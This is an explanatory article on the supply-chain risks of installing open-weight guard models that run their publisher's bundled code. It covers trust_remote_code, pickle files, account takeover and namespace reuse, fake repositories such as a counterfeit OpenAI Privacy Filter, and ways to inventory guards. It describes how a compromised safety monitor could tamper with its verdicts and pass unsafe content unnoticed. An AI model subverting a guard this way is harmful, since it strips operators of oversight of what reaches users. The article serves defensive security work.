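# Installing third-party guard models that run their publisher's code: supply-chain risks and safeguards

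## What a guard model is and what runs when it is loaded

A guard model is a classifier that screens the traffic of another AI system. It reads users' prompts, the system's replies, or both, and gives each one a verdict of safe or unsafe under a written policy. The technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents guards as a separate layer, so that operators do not have to rely only on the restraint the main model learned in training. Many guards are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters (the weights) and run them. Operators can get them from a model hub such as Hugging Face, which hosts each model in a versioned folder called a repository.

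Some repositories contain Python files alongside the weights, and loading the model runs those files on the operator's machine. A company that installs a guard to keep harmful output from its customers may therefore be running a stranger's code where all its chatbot's traffic passes.

### A chatbot behind a downloaded guard

A company might run a customer-service chatbot on its own servers and screen it with Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a four-billion-parameter guard model from Qwen, Alibaba Cloud's model group. Qwen trained the Qwen3Guard series on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. The guard reads each customer message in full before the chatbot replies. If the message passes, the chatbot starts its reply, and the guard scores that reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It rates content as safe, controversial or unsafe, and assigns a category, such as violence or personal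 data, to anything not rated safe.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) explains that a guard that screens replies usually only supplies a signal, and the application decides whether to cut the reply off, replace it with a safe text, or let it finish and send it to review. The paper also reports that most production deployments now have one guard for the prompt and one for the reply.

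The application's decision can depend on a single word. *DARWIN* (2026), a study of attacks on language models and defences against them, lists how software reads the output of six guards. For Llama Guard 3, the software looks for the word "safe" or "unsafe", and for Granite Guardian, a yes or no. For ShieldGemma, it compares the probabilities of the next word being "Yes" or "No". The guard prompts in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) also require the first line to read "safe" or "unsafe". A wrapper then turns the word into pass or fail. According to the documentation page *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, mozilla.ai's wrapper for the Qwen guard passes only "safe" by default. It also fails closed, meaning that content does not pass if the guard returns no usable verdict.

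### What the repository holds

The repository that Qwen publishes for this guard takes up 8.07 GB, nearly all of it weights.

| File | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two `.safetensors` files | 8.05 GB | The weights |
| `config.json` | 1.51 kB | Settings from which the library builds the model |
| `configuration_qwen3.py` | 11.8 kB | Python code that defines those settings |
| `modeling_qwen3_guard.py` | 28.7 kB | Python code for the layers and their calculations |
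| Tokenizer files | about 16 MB | Rules for cutting text into tokens |
| `README.md` | 14.6 kB | The model card, with loading instructions |

The two Python files are the bundled code, which is Python in a model repository that runs on the deployer's machine when the model loads. They make up about 40 KB of 8 GB. Code is an even smaller share of leolee99's *PIGuard*, a guard that detects prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). It has 738 MB of weights and a 973-byte model-definition file.

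A standard design needs only weights and settings, because Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, already contains the code for many architectures. The configuration file only has to name one of them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026), a survey of five model hubs, explains why this doesn't work for newer designs. A configuration file can describe early neural networks because they consist of standard layers, but it cannot express a custom attention mechanism or a new preprocessing step. Developers of such models have to ship the code along with the weights, or every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. Qwen's guard is a mild case. It uses Qwen's ordinary language model with extra output layers that score every token, and the code for those layers is bundled with the model. About 1.7% of the repositories that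 Siddiq and colleagues counted on Hugging Face bundle custom code.

### The loading call, step by step

Loading takes a line or two of Python that call a function named `from_pretrained` with the name of the repository. Hugging Face explains the general sequence in its guides *Loading models* and *Customizing models*, and the source file *dynamic_module_utils.py* contains the handling of bundled code in the library's 4.x releases. For a model with bundled code, the steps are these:

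1. The library fetches `config.json` and reads the model type. If the author has shipped code, the same file has an entry, `auto_map`, that points to the class to load. (A class is the blueprint from which Python builds an object, in this case the model.)
2. The library checks for permission to run that code. The option is `trust_remote_code`, the trust setting. If the caller has left it undecided and the library has no code of its own for the model type, the 4.x loader asks at the terminal and gives up with an error after 15 seconds.
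3. With permission, the library downloads the Python file, lists the outside packages that the file imports, and tries to import each one. If a package is missing, loading stops with an error message that contains the command to install it.
4. The library copies the file into a cache for code, in a subfolder named after the commit hash, the 40-character identifier of one exact version of the repository.
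5. Python executes the file. This defines the class, and it also runs any other statement at the top level of the file.
6. The library builds the model from the class, at first with random weights, and then reads the published weights into it.

Loading functions should check for the operator's permission before downloading the publisher's code, so that an operator who declines doesn't end up with that code on disk. In September 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a note on one Transformers function that downloaded the code before checking. The note confirms that the main loading functions check first.

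The operator grants a broad permission at step 2. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* documentation says the setting is off by default and advises turning it on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. Once it is on, the bundled code has the same privileges as any other local Python program under that account, so it can open any files and network connections that the account can. Unless the caller specifies a version, the library loads the newest one on the main branch, so the permission given today also covers files that the publisher adds or changes later.

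Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 developer discussions of the setting and its PyTorch counterpart, and found that many users underestimate what it permits. Some believed that it only lets the library load metadata. Others confused it with choosing a version and assumed that naming a revision turns the permission on, or the reverse. Hugging Face notes in a June 2026 code change, *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*, that `from_pretrained` also requires the setting for custom model code on local disk, so downloading the repository first does not remove the need for it. vLLM, an engine for serving models to many users, has a loading function that works like the Transformers one and takes the same setting.

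Bundled code also keeps running after the model loads. In Qwen's example, the application gets each verdict by calling `stream_moderate_from_ids`, a function in the guard's own model code. That code runs for every prompt and every token of every reply.

### Three routes for someone else's code

Bundled code is the most visible route onto the machine, because the operator has to switch it on.

Some weights files can also make a program run code during deserialization, the step in loading a model that rebuilds objects in memory from a saved file. Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects and the traditional one for PyTorch weights, allows this. Safetensors does not, because it stores only numbers and their descriptions. Hugging Face calls pickle insecure, and its library loads the safetensors file whenever the repository has one. A pickle file can carry this risk even in a repository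 that contains no Python files.

The third route is the guard's dependencies, the packages it needs to run. Bundled code can require packages that the operator would not otherwise have installed. The worked example in Hugging Face's guide to custom models, for instance, imports an image library called timm. If a package is missing, the error message at step 3 of the loading sequence gives the install command, and a hurried engineer will paste it. The packages run with the same privileges as the bundled code.

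Besides the Transformers method, Qwen describes a faster setup for its guard with SGLang, another serving engine. The example for that setup doesn't mention the trust setting, but it asks the operator to download and install a special branch of SGLang's source code. Third-party code therefore comes in through the package installer instead, where no consent prompt appears. According to mozilla.ai, the guard's bundled code also relies on functions that version 5 of Transformers removed, so anyone who loads the guard with that code has to stay on an older release.

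### How hostile code could get into the repository

Siddiq and colleagues set out three scenarios in which an attacker uses bundled code against the people who load a model.

In the first, a malicious copy, the attacker downloads a harmless model, adds a payload to its code, and uploads the result under another account as an improved or more compatible version. Honest copies are common and look much the same from the outside. For example, AgentGuard's *PIGuard onnx* converts PIGuard to a different file format. There is no sign of anything wrong with it, and an engineer could have good reasons to prefer it, since it offers a file half the size of the full-precision one and supplies a tokenizer file that the original repository has only as an empty pointer. Names don't reliably identify the original either. PIGuard's developers first released it as InjecGuard and renamed it over a licensing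 problem, so an engineer could reasonably search for either name.

In the second scenario, an attacker takes over a trusted maintainer's account and changes the code in the genuine repository. Siddiq and colleagues expect users to be more willing to turn on the trust setting in this case, because the name, download count and any verification badge are all real. An operator who checks only who published the guard would install the altered code. An operator who had pinned the guard to an earlier version would not receive the change.

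The third is tampering on the way, in which the attacker alters the files between the hub and the running program. This can happen at a mirror, in a company's proxy server, or in the cache where the operator's machine keeps earlier downloads. The original repository stays clean, so inspecting it on the hub reveals nothing, and a poisoned cache can keep supplying the altered code without further network traffic. CERT/CC and Hugging Face disagree about how easily the wrong cached code could run by accident. CERT/CC's note warned that stale files in the code cache might run during a later, trusted load. Hugging Face rejected this in a statement attached to the note, arguing that the commit hash in each cache path keeps two repositories, or two versions of one, from sharing a location. That argument addresses collisions but not an attacker who can already write to the cache folder, which is the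 case Siddiq and colleagues have in mind.

These are scenarios, and the survey does not estimate how often they occur. When its researchers ran malware signatures over the repositories with custom code, the matches were mostly file-format markers and checks for virtual machines, with no clear evidence of embedded malware. Siddiq and colleagues add that developers with little security experience can cause harm unintentionally when they leave passwords in their code or write unsafe start-up routines, both of which others can exploit later.

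### What changes when the component is a guard

Everything so far applies to any downloaded model, but a guard differs first in what data passes through it. An operator might give an experimental model a few test prompts, but a guard receives every message and reply. If the chatbot uses tools or searches documents, its replies may also quote tool output or text from those documents. Qwen's list of categories includes ID numbers, medical records and account passwords, which a guard can flag only if the operator sends them through it.

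The process that runs the guard may also have access to credentials. The loader can use a hub access token stored on the machine to fetch private models, and a server in a cloud account often holds keys to other services. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, lists cloud credentials among the things hostile code could expose when a model loads.

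Users of a broken translation model see bad translations, but a guard that wrongly answers "safe" leaves the same record as if nobody had misbehaved. Failing closed doesn't prevent this, because the wrapper fails closed only when the verdict is missing or unreadable.

A compromised guard can therefore do two kinds of damage. Host compromise means that hostile code uses the machine to read files, copy conversations, steal credentials or reach other systems on the network. Verdict tampering means that the guard returns different labels than an uncompromised copy would, for all traffic or only for some of it. Bundled code can do both, since it runs with the account's privileges and also computes the verdicts. Weights in safetensors format cannot open a file or a network connection, but they determine what the guard labels safe, so altered weights can change verdicts without running any code.

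An accidental fault in HaloGuard 2.0 suggests how hard partial tampering might be to detect. Lenin and colleagues found that their first version had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the reply, because in almost 98% of its unsafe training examples the harm began with the first token. On matched pairs, where one prompt has a safe and an unsafe answer, it got only 13.9% right. Yet across six standard benchmarks it averaged 72.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. That score suggests a mediocre guard rather than a broken one. The developers found the fault because they built a test for it. Someone who altered a guard on purpose could choose a fault that affects far fewer inputs, which an average score would be even less likely to reveal.

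The two kinds of damage also need different defences. A sandbox limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. It can keep hostile code away from the rest of the company's systems, but the code inside it still produces every verdict and can falsify them. Testing the guard on known examples may expose false verdicts, but it will not reveal a stolen password, and a thief has good reason to leave the verdicts unchanged to avoid detection.

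## Finding out which guard models need their publisher's code

An operator who installs one guard may unknowingly run code from a second publisher. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots, includes a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. The detector is a small NVIDIA classifier that works on numbers computed from each prompt by a second model, from the data company Snowflake. Snowflake's model has bundled code. An inventory therefore has to cover every model a guard loads, including those a library downloads on its own.

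The checks take a few minutes per repository. For each repository, the operator can record the publisher, the exact version, any Python files, the weights format, the required packages, and the line of code that turns on the trust setting.

### The tag, the files and the configuration

Hugging Face puts a `custom_code` tag on the page of a repository that has bundled code. The tag appears on leolee99's PIGuard and Qwen's streaming guard, but not on Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, which is from the same series as the streaming guard and writes its verdict as ordinary text.

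The file list is the next thing to look at. Siddiq and colleagues had to sort more than two million repositories for their survey of model hubs, and their sorting rule also works as a checklist. They counted a repository as having custom code if it met any of these conditions:

- It had the `custom_code` tag.
- It contained a file named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`.
- It contained a Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`.

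Not every Python file in a repository runs when the model loads. Besides its model-definition file, PIGuard's repository has `load_model.py`, `save_model.py` and `inference_examples.py`, which look like helper scripts. To find the code that can run during loading, Siddiq and colleagues used a program that traces function calls, starting from the files in the checklist. It found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run during loading. An operator can set the other files aside at first but should still list them, since a later update may make the loading code import one of them.

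The third place to check is `config.json`, because an `auto_map` entry can point to a file in a different repository. Salesforce's *SweRankEmbed-Small*, a search model, has the `custom_code` tag but no configuration code of its own, because its configuration points to Snowflake's code. Hugging Face's commit page *Upload folder using huggingface_hub* shows that both `auto_map` entries begin with the name of Snowflake's repository, followed by two hyphens and the name of a file there. Anyone who loads Salesforce's model with the trust setting on runs Snowflake's code, and reading Salesforce's repository would not reveal what that code does. The operator has to follow each entry to its repository and repeat the checks there. The tokenizer's configuration file can also have such entries.

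### What the model card asks for

A model card usually has a loading example, and it's tempting to treat the example as the answer. It can mislead in both directions.

Some examples turn on the trust setting when the model may not need it. In FriendliAI's *HaloGuard1 Gen 4B*, a copy of that guard's card, the example sets `trust_remote_code=True` while loading a model class that Transformers already contains. inclusionAI's *SingGuard 8b* turns the setting on in both loading calls, but it also includes instructions for upgrading old versions of Transformers to one that supports Qwen3-VL, the general model the guard is built on. People who copy these lines give the publisher standing permission to run code, which the guard may not need.

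Other examples leave out the setting even though the model needs it. The card for netis-ai's multilingual guard, *RavenGuard-Gen*, describes it as a `trust_remote_code` model with its own architecture in the repository, but the vLLM and SGLang commands on the same page don't include the setting. An engineer who read only those commands would wrongly conclude that RavenGuard doesn't need its publisher's code.

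In most doubtful cases, the operator can find out by loading the guard on an isolated test machine with the setting explicitly off, then asking it for a verdict on a few known examples. If Transformers has no code of its own for the architecture, loading should stop with an error. The known examples are needed because a guard can load without working correctly. Qwen's streaming guard, for instance, has the model type `qwen3`, which Transformers supports, so with the setting off the library may build an ordinary Qwen3 model without the extra layers that score each token. Qwen notes in a comment in its example code that the streaming guard requires the setting to be on.

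The card also lists most of the extra packages. RavenGuard needs `torch`, `tiktoken`, `rustbpe` and `filelock` in addition to Transformers. A guard without bundled code can also have unusual requirements. Meta released Llama Guard 4, its 12-billion-parameter guard for text and images, on April 29, 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, users at that time had to install a special build of Transformers straight from GitHub, along with a package called `hf_xet`. The loading example uses a built-in class and no trust setting, so the guard ran on Hugging Face's code, but on a build that was not a normal release.

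Hugging Face's release note *huggingface/transformers v4.51.3-LlamaGuard-preview* describes the build as a snapshot of the library's main branch, outside the usual version numbering, and says any fixes would go into the same preview. Support was due in the next regular release, 4.52.0. NVIDIA's overview still has the preview command, so an engineer who follows it today needlessly installs a superseded snapshot. Hugging Face's announcement gave the same installation instructions for Llama Prompt Guard 2, a pair of much smaller classifiers (86 million and 22 million parameters) that detect jailbreaks and prompt injection.

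A guard model can also require packages for a feature that the operator doesn't use. The *Llama Guard* page in mozilla.ai's documentation explains that its wrapper supports the text-only Llama Guard 3 but deliberately leaves out version 4, because the newer guard needs two image-processing packages, `pillow` and `torchvision`, and the wrapper only accepts text. A company that screens a text chatbot could choose the older guard for the same reason.

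### Libraries that turn the setting on themselves

Many operators install a library that offers several guards through one interface, and the library loads the model for them. The trust setting may then be on even though nobody at the company turned it on.

mozilla.ai's wrapper for Qwen's streaming guard works this way. The operator can supply a custom loader, in which case it must have the setting on, but by default the wrapper creates one that loads the bundled code. The *Qwen3Guard-Stream* page says so openly, so a careful reader will find out.

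The jailbreak detector in NeMo Guardrails also needs its publisher's code, but this is easier to miss. NVIDIA's user guide, *Jailbreak Protection*, names the Snowflake model and gives a one-line command for installing `transformers` and `torch`, but it does not mention the trust setting. The setting appears in the library's source code, in the class that loads the model. A 2026 change to NeMo Guardrails also added it to the tokenizer call. The code it allows to run is longer than Qwen's. Snowflake's repository contains a 52.6 kB Python file for the model and another of about 2 kB for its configuration.

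The same change replaced the classifier's pickle file, which NVIDIA's *NemoGuard-JailbreakDetect* repository held in September 2025, with an ONNX file. ONNX is a format that describes a model as a graph of standard operations. NVIDIA listed the switch in the notes for version 0.22.0, released in May 2026. An operator on an older version of the toolkit has two entries to make for this detector: bundled code from Snowflake and a pickle from NVIDIA. After the upgrade, only the Snowflake entry remains.

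The operator can search the installed source of every guard library, including the copies inside container images, for `trust_remote_code`. Each match needs a brief check, because some libraries only pass on a value that the caller chose. If a line sets the value to `True`, the operator adds it to the inventory with the name of the model it loads.

Inventory entries also go out of date. According to the model card for Nomic AI's *nomic-embed-text-v1.5*, which has the same basic architecture as Snowflake's model, the setting will no longer be needed from Transformers 5.5.0 onwards. Transformers will then have its own code for that architecture. Snowflake's model may benefit too, but a guard library with the setting hard-coded will keep requesting the bundled code until someone edits that line. It makes sense to repeat the inventory whenever Transformers or a guard library gets a major update.

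### Guards with and without bundled code

The table covers six guards, including OpenGuardrails-Text-2510, which has not been discussed yet. This guard from OpenGuardrails is built on Qwen3 and detects both unsafe content and prompt injection. Its repository has no `custom_code` tag.

| Guard model | Publisher | Weights format | Trust setting | Packages and versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | leolee99 | Safetensors | On | Transformers |
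| RavenGuard-Gen | netis-ai | Safetensors | On | Transformers, `torch`, `tiktoken`, `rustbpe`, `filelock` |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Qwen | Safetensors | On | Transformers from 4.51 up to, but not including, 5; or SGLang from a source branch |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Qwen | Safetensors | Not needed | Transformers 4.51.0 or later; or vLLM |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Safetensors | Not needed | Transformers 4.52.0 or later, `hf_xet`, image packages |
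| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | OpenGuardrails | Safetensors | Not needed | A library that reads weights compressed with GPTQ |

NeMo's jailbreak detector needs separate rows for its two parts. NVIDIA's classifier is now an ONNX file with no bundled code, while Snowflake's model uses safetensors and loads with the setting that allows publisher code turned on. The detector's package list in the 2026 change includes `torch`, `torchvision`, `einops`, `onnxruntime` and Transformers 5.3.0 or later. Qwen's streaming guard stops working at Transformers 5, so an operator who wants both has to keep them in separate Python environments.

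An operator who wants to avoid bundled code can also consider ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard. Their developers built them from general language models (Gemma, Granite and gpt-oss) that Transformers supports directly. The same checks apply to the exact repository, since anyone can upload a modified copy.

Qwen offers two variants of its guard, and an operator who avoids bundled code might have to give up the streaming one. FriendliAI's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*, a copy of the model card, loads the Gen variant without the trust setting and reads the verdict from a line of generated text. vLLM's *Qwen3Guard-Gen Usage Guide* also serves it without the setting. The Gen variant suits a company that can hold back each reply until the chatbot has finished it. A company that shows replies as the chatbot writes them has reason to want the streaming variant, which can flag a reply partway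 through, but it must then accept Qwen's code or find another guard.

The reason to choose RavenGuard would be its accuracy in particular languages. netis-ai trained the underlying 0.8-billion-parameter model from scratch, with its own tokenizer, and so had to ship code for it. On 500 examples from ChineseSafe, a Chinese safety benchmark, netis-ai reports an F1 score of 86.3 for RavenGuard and 70.2 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen. On 2,039 responses in 17 languages from another benchmark, PolyGuard, RavenGuard scores 83.1, below both the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen (88.6) and the 0.6-billion-parameter version (85.5). An operator with mostly Chinese traffic might decide that RavenGuard is worth the work of reviewing its code. Based on these scores, an operator with mixed traffic would do better with a guard that needs no such review.

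RavenGuard's card also describes an accidental fault in the model's bundled code that can affect verdicts. To process several messages at once, software normally pads the shorter ones to equal length and passes along a mask that marks the padding. The bundled code doesn't yet use the mask, so it would score a left-padded batch incorrectly without showing an error. netis-ai tells users to submit one message at a time, but an engineer who skipped the card and batched messages for speed could get wrong verdicts.

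Derivatives need their own entries in the inventory. *Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B-bnb-fp4*, published by the account iskiai, is a compressed version of Qwen's streaming guard, and its loading example also has the trust setting on. A decision to trust Qwen doesn't extend to iskiai, even if their Python files are identical today. New guards with the setting on continue to appear, such as auren-research's *Lunaris Guard v0.2*, a classifier for injection attempts in text from users and tools.

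Most of these models need bundled code because their publishers built something that Transformers did not yet support, so the need for it is not a sign of malice. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open-weight models, also loads with bundled code, and Siddiq and colleagues use it as their example of the practice.

### How common bundled code is

For their survey of model hubs, Siddiq and colleagues started with a published list of 15 and kept the five that were public, let researchers retrieve information on every repository, worked with standard loading functions, and allowed custom code. The last column of the table lists the checks that each hub documented as of October 2025.

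| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Checks on uploaded models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | Automated scans of every upload |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | No scans documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | No scans documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | No scans documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | Maintainers review each submission |

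Siddiq and colleagues give the total as around 45,000 repositories, but the rows add up to 46,097. Some models probably appear more than once. OpenCSG gained 3,863 of its repositories with custom code in August 2024, which they attribute to a new feature for copying repositories in bulk from other hubs. They counted repositories that contain certain tags or files and did not test whether each model would load with the setting off. A leftover `__init__.py` is enough for inclusion, so the number of models that need their publisher's code could be lower.

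Developers created fewer than a hundred such repositories a month on Hugging Face in late 2022, and a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3 that month, and Siddiq and colleagues link the peak to the many adapted versions that followed. About 64% of the custom models on Hugging Face generate text. The survey has no separate figure for guard models.

### What the scanners flagged

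Siddiq and colleagues then ran four scanning tools on the Python files that could run during loading. All four inspect code without executing it. These are the results for Hugging Face:

| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most frequent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Risky habits in Python code | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements, 78% of findings |
| Semgrep | Code that matches known insecure patterns | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy used inside PyTorch code, 42% |
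| CodeQL | Unsafe paths that data can take through a program | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons whose timing might leak a secret, 98% |
| YARA | Text and byte patterns associated with malware | 2,562 (6.98%) | The marker of a 3D file format, 83% |

Most of Bandit's findings are minor. It flags `assert` statements, which stop a program when a condition is false, because Python can be run with them turned off. The most common high-severity finding, a web-page template that doesn't neutralise hostile input, accounts for 56 of roughly 95,000 findings.

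Some of the less frequent findings deserve an operator's attention. Semgrep reported 1,557 uses of pickle in PyTorch code and 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Bandit found 3,803 places where bundled code downloads something else from Hugging Face unsafely, typically without naming a fixed version. A guard with such a line can fetch new material each time it starts, so the inventory should include whatever it fetches. Bandit also reported 10,097 possible hard-coded passwords. Many of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit flags fixed text in variables with "token" in their names, which are common in language-model code.

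Bandit flagged about 32% of OpenCSG's repositories with custom code, mostly for the same minor issues. On PyTorch Hub, it flagged 12 of 26 repositories. The most common weakness there was more serious: code that passes commands to the operating system.

In the malware results, YARA's most frequent matches on Hugging Face after the 3D file marker were references to two virtual-machine programs, VirtualBox and QEMU, with 1,260 matches each. Malware sometimes checks whether it is running in a virtual machine so that it can hide its malicious behavior from analysts. The paper's conclusion refers to "malicious code" in the evasion category, but its results don't support that wording.

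Siddiq and colleagues also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, scanners that look mainly at saved model files. None reported anything in the code that runs during loading, but these tools are mostly not designed to judge Python source files, so the result offers limited reassurance. The survey's four main tools can also miss things, because Python programs can choose what to import while they run, and a scanner that only reads the code may not follow those imports. The survey found no confirmed attack among tens of thousands of repositories, but it could have missed a well-hidden one.

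### What the hubs leave to the operator

Hugging Face had by far the most protection of the five hubs. It scanned each upload for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords, and used scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. It also showed a warning banner for models that need the trust setting. Siddiq and colleagues point out that the copy-and-paste examples on model cards, where engineers pick up the setting, had no such warning. The hub's verified badge confirms an organisation's identity but doesn't mean anyone has audited its code.

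PyTorch Hub prompted users to decide whether to run code from an unfamiliar repository. ModelScope showed warnings only after the download. OpenMMLab was the only hub where maintainers reviewed every contribution first, which is feasible for 16 repositories but seems impractical for two million. No hub offered comprehensive sandboxing for bundled code during loading, so operators who wanted the code confined had to do it themselves.

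### What developers get wrong about the setting

The last part of the survey draws on 612 posts: 297 pull requests (proposed code changes), 222 issue reports and 27 discussions on GitHub; 39 discussions on Hugging Face; and 27 posts on Stack Overflow. Two researchers selected them by hand from a much larger set of search results. They agreed only moderately on which posts were relevant (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The posts come from people who had a problem or wanted to propose a change, so they can show which misunderstandings exist but not how common they are among all users.

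Some developers mistakenly believed that the setting only loads metadata, that it chooses a version, or that it works identically for every model and framework. Others could not work out where to put it or which parts of a repository it would run. Higher-level functions sometimes failed to pass the setting to the underlying loader, and the model then failed without a useful error message. Some managed cloud services restricted bundled code altogether, so a guard that worked on a developer's laptop could be impossible to deploy on those services.

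Several developers did not want to run the code, and some of them copied the repository and edited its files, or changed the library itself to get around the requirement. Siddiq and colleagues warn that these workarounds create maintenance and security problems. They also make an inventory harder, because an edited copy on a company server no longer has a hub page, a tag or a publisher who will update it. Asking engineers whether their guards use remote code will miss some of these copies, so the search has to include the company's own file stores and source code.

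## Confirming who published the component

The inventory lists a publisher for each guard, but so far that name comes from the guard's own page. On Hugging Face, a model's full name consists of an account name and a model name, as in `Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B`. Anyone can upload a model called `Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B` to their own account, but only one account at a time can be named `Qwen`, so the operator needs to find out who runs that account.

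### A fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a way to build stronger privacy protection into applications. Privacy Filter gives no verdicts, so it isn't a guard model, but it does a similar job. A company would install it to protect its users and pass their unredacted text through it.

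OpenAI publishes the model as `openai/privacy-filter`. In early May, a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` appeared on the hub, and on May 7 researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in it. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. They changed one part of the instructions, telling users to download the repository and run a batch file on Windows or a script called `loader.py` on Linux or macOS.

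The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attackers could change that command at any time without touching the repository. On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that ended with a credential stealer, which took screenshots and collected saved browser passwords and session cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and file-transfer program settings. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message. The theft would have failed on a guard server running Linux, but an engineer who first tried the model on a Windows laptop could have had the logins to that server stolen.

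Victims ran the script directly, so Transformers never prompted them for permission. Turning off the trust setting on every machine and accepting only safetensors files would not have protected a company. Even a trial run might have looked harmless, because the stealer checked for virtual machines and analysis tools.

The repository reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and its evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made up of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed an account named anthfu, where HiddenLayer found six more repositories, dating from April 24, with nearly the same loader.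 Their names referred to popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* says the attackers probably generated some of the 244,000 downloads to push the repository up the ranking. Neither account says how many machines were infected, and the download count doesn't show how many victims there were.

HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, whose security team confirmed that it broke the hub's terms and removed it. HiddenLayer told people who had already run the script on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, wipe it and replace every credential stored on it.

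### The fake Qwen2 models

The trust setting did matter in a campaign that began in September 2026. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, according to a Russian-language news report, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, an older model from the group that makes Qwen3Guard, and targeted people who run models on their own GPU servers with the tools Xinference and GPUStack. If they loaded one of the repositories with the trust setting on, the malicious code ran before any model did.

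The most popular of the repositories, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained a script instead of a real model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

By October 28, this repository accounted for 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. Its other evidence suggests that the attacker gained little. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

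Hugging Face's upload scanners did not flag the repository. According to Antipov, they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what the Python code did. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts linked to the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By the time Antipov's report came out on October 31, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy under another account was still online.

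The Qwen2 campaign is a confirmed attack through bundled code, which Siddiq and colleagues had described only as a scenario. The account name could have exposed it, because Qwen publishes under `Qwen`, not `MENXIANGYU`. `Open-OSS` likewise differs from OpenAI's account name, `openai`, but the two are easier to confuse because "OSS" is a common abbreviation for open-source software and appears in the names of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

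### Account names that change hands

A matching account name does not confirm who published a model if someone else has taken over the name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face user or organisation account. The new holder can then upload a model under the old model's name, and programs that load the model by name will download the new files.

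What users notice depends on what the original owner did before deleting the account:

| Original owner's action | While nobody holds the old name | After a stranger registers it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the account and its models | Loading fails, because the model is gone | Loading works again, with the stranger's files |
| Moved the model to another account, then deleted the old one | Loading works, because the hub redirects to the new location | Loading still works, but the stranger's files replace the redirect |

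The redirect makes the move harder to detect because nothing stops working. This could easily happen with a guard. Suppose a larger company buys the start-up that made the guard, moves the models to its own account and closes the old one. Customers who never changed the name in their code would keep getting the genuine guard until someone else registered the start-up's old account name.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the problem on two cloud services with catalogues of ready-to-deploy models. Google's Vertex AI still listed several Hugging Face models as verified although their owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and recreated the model, a text classifier like many small guards, adding code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the dedicated container it ran in, which had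 limited reach. The same test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry gave them the permissions of the Azure endpoint that ran the model. They removed the added code after each demonstration.

They also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models under names anyone could claim. Some of these references were defaults, used when the user doesn't choose a model. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, also offered several affected models.

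After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning every day for models whose owners have disappeared. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks their deployment. This should catch most abandoned names, but it might miss one that a stranger registers between two scans, because the model would have an owner again. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no similar change at either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed. Their report covers their own tests and has no example of criminals using the method.

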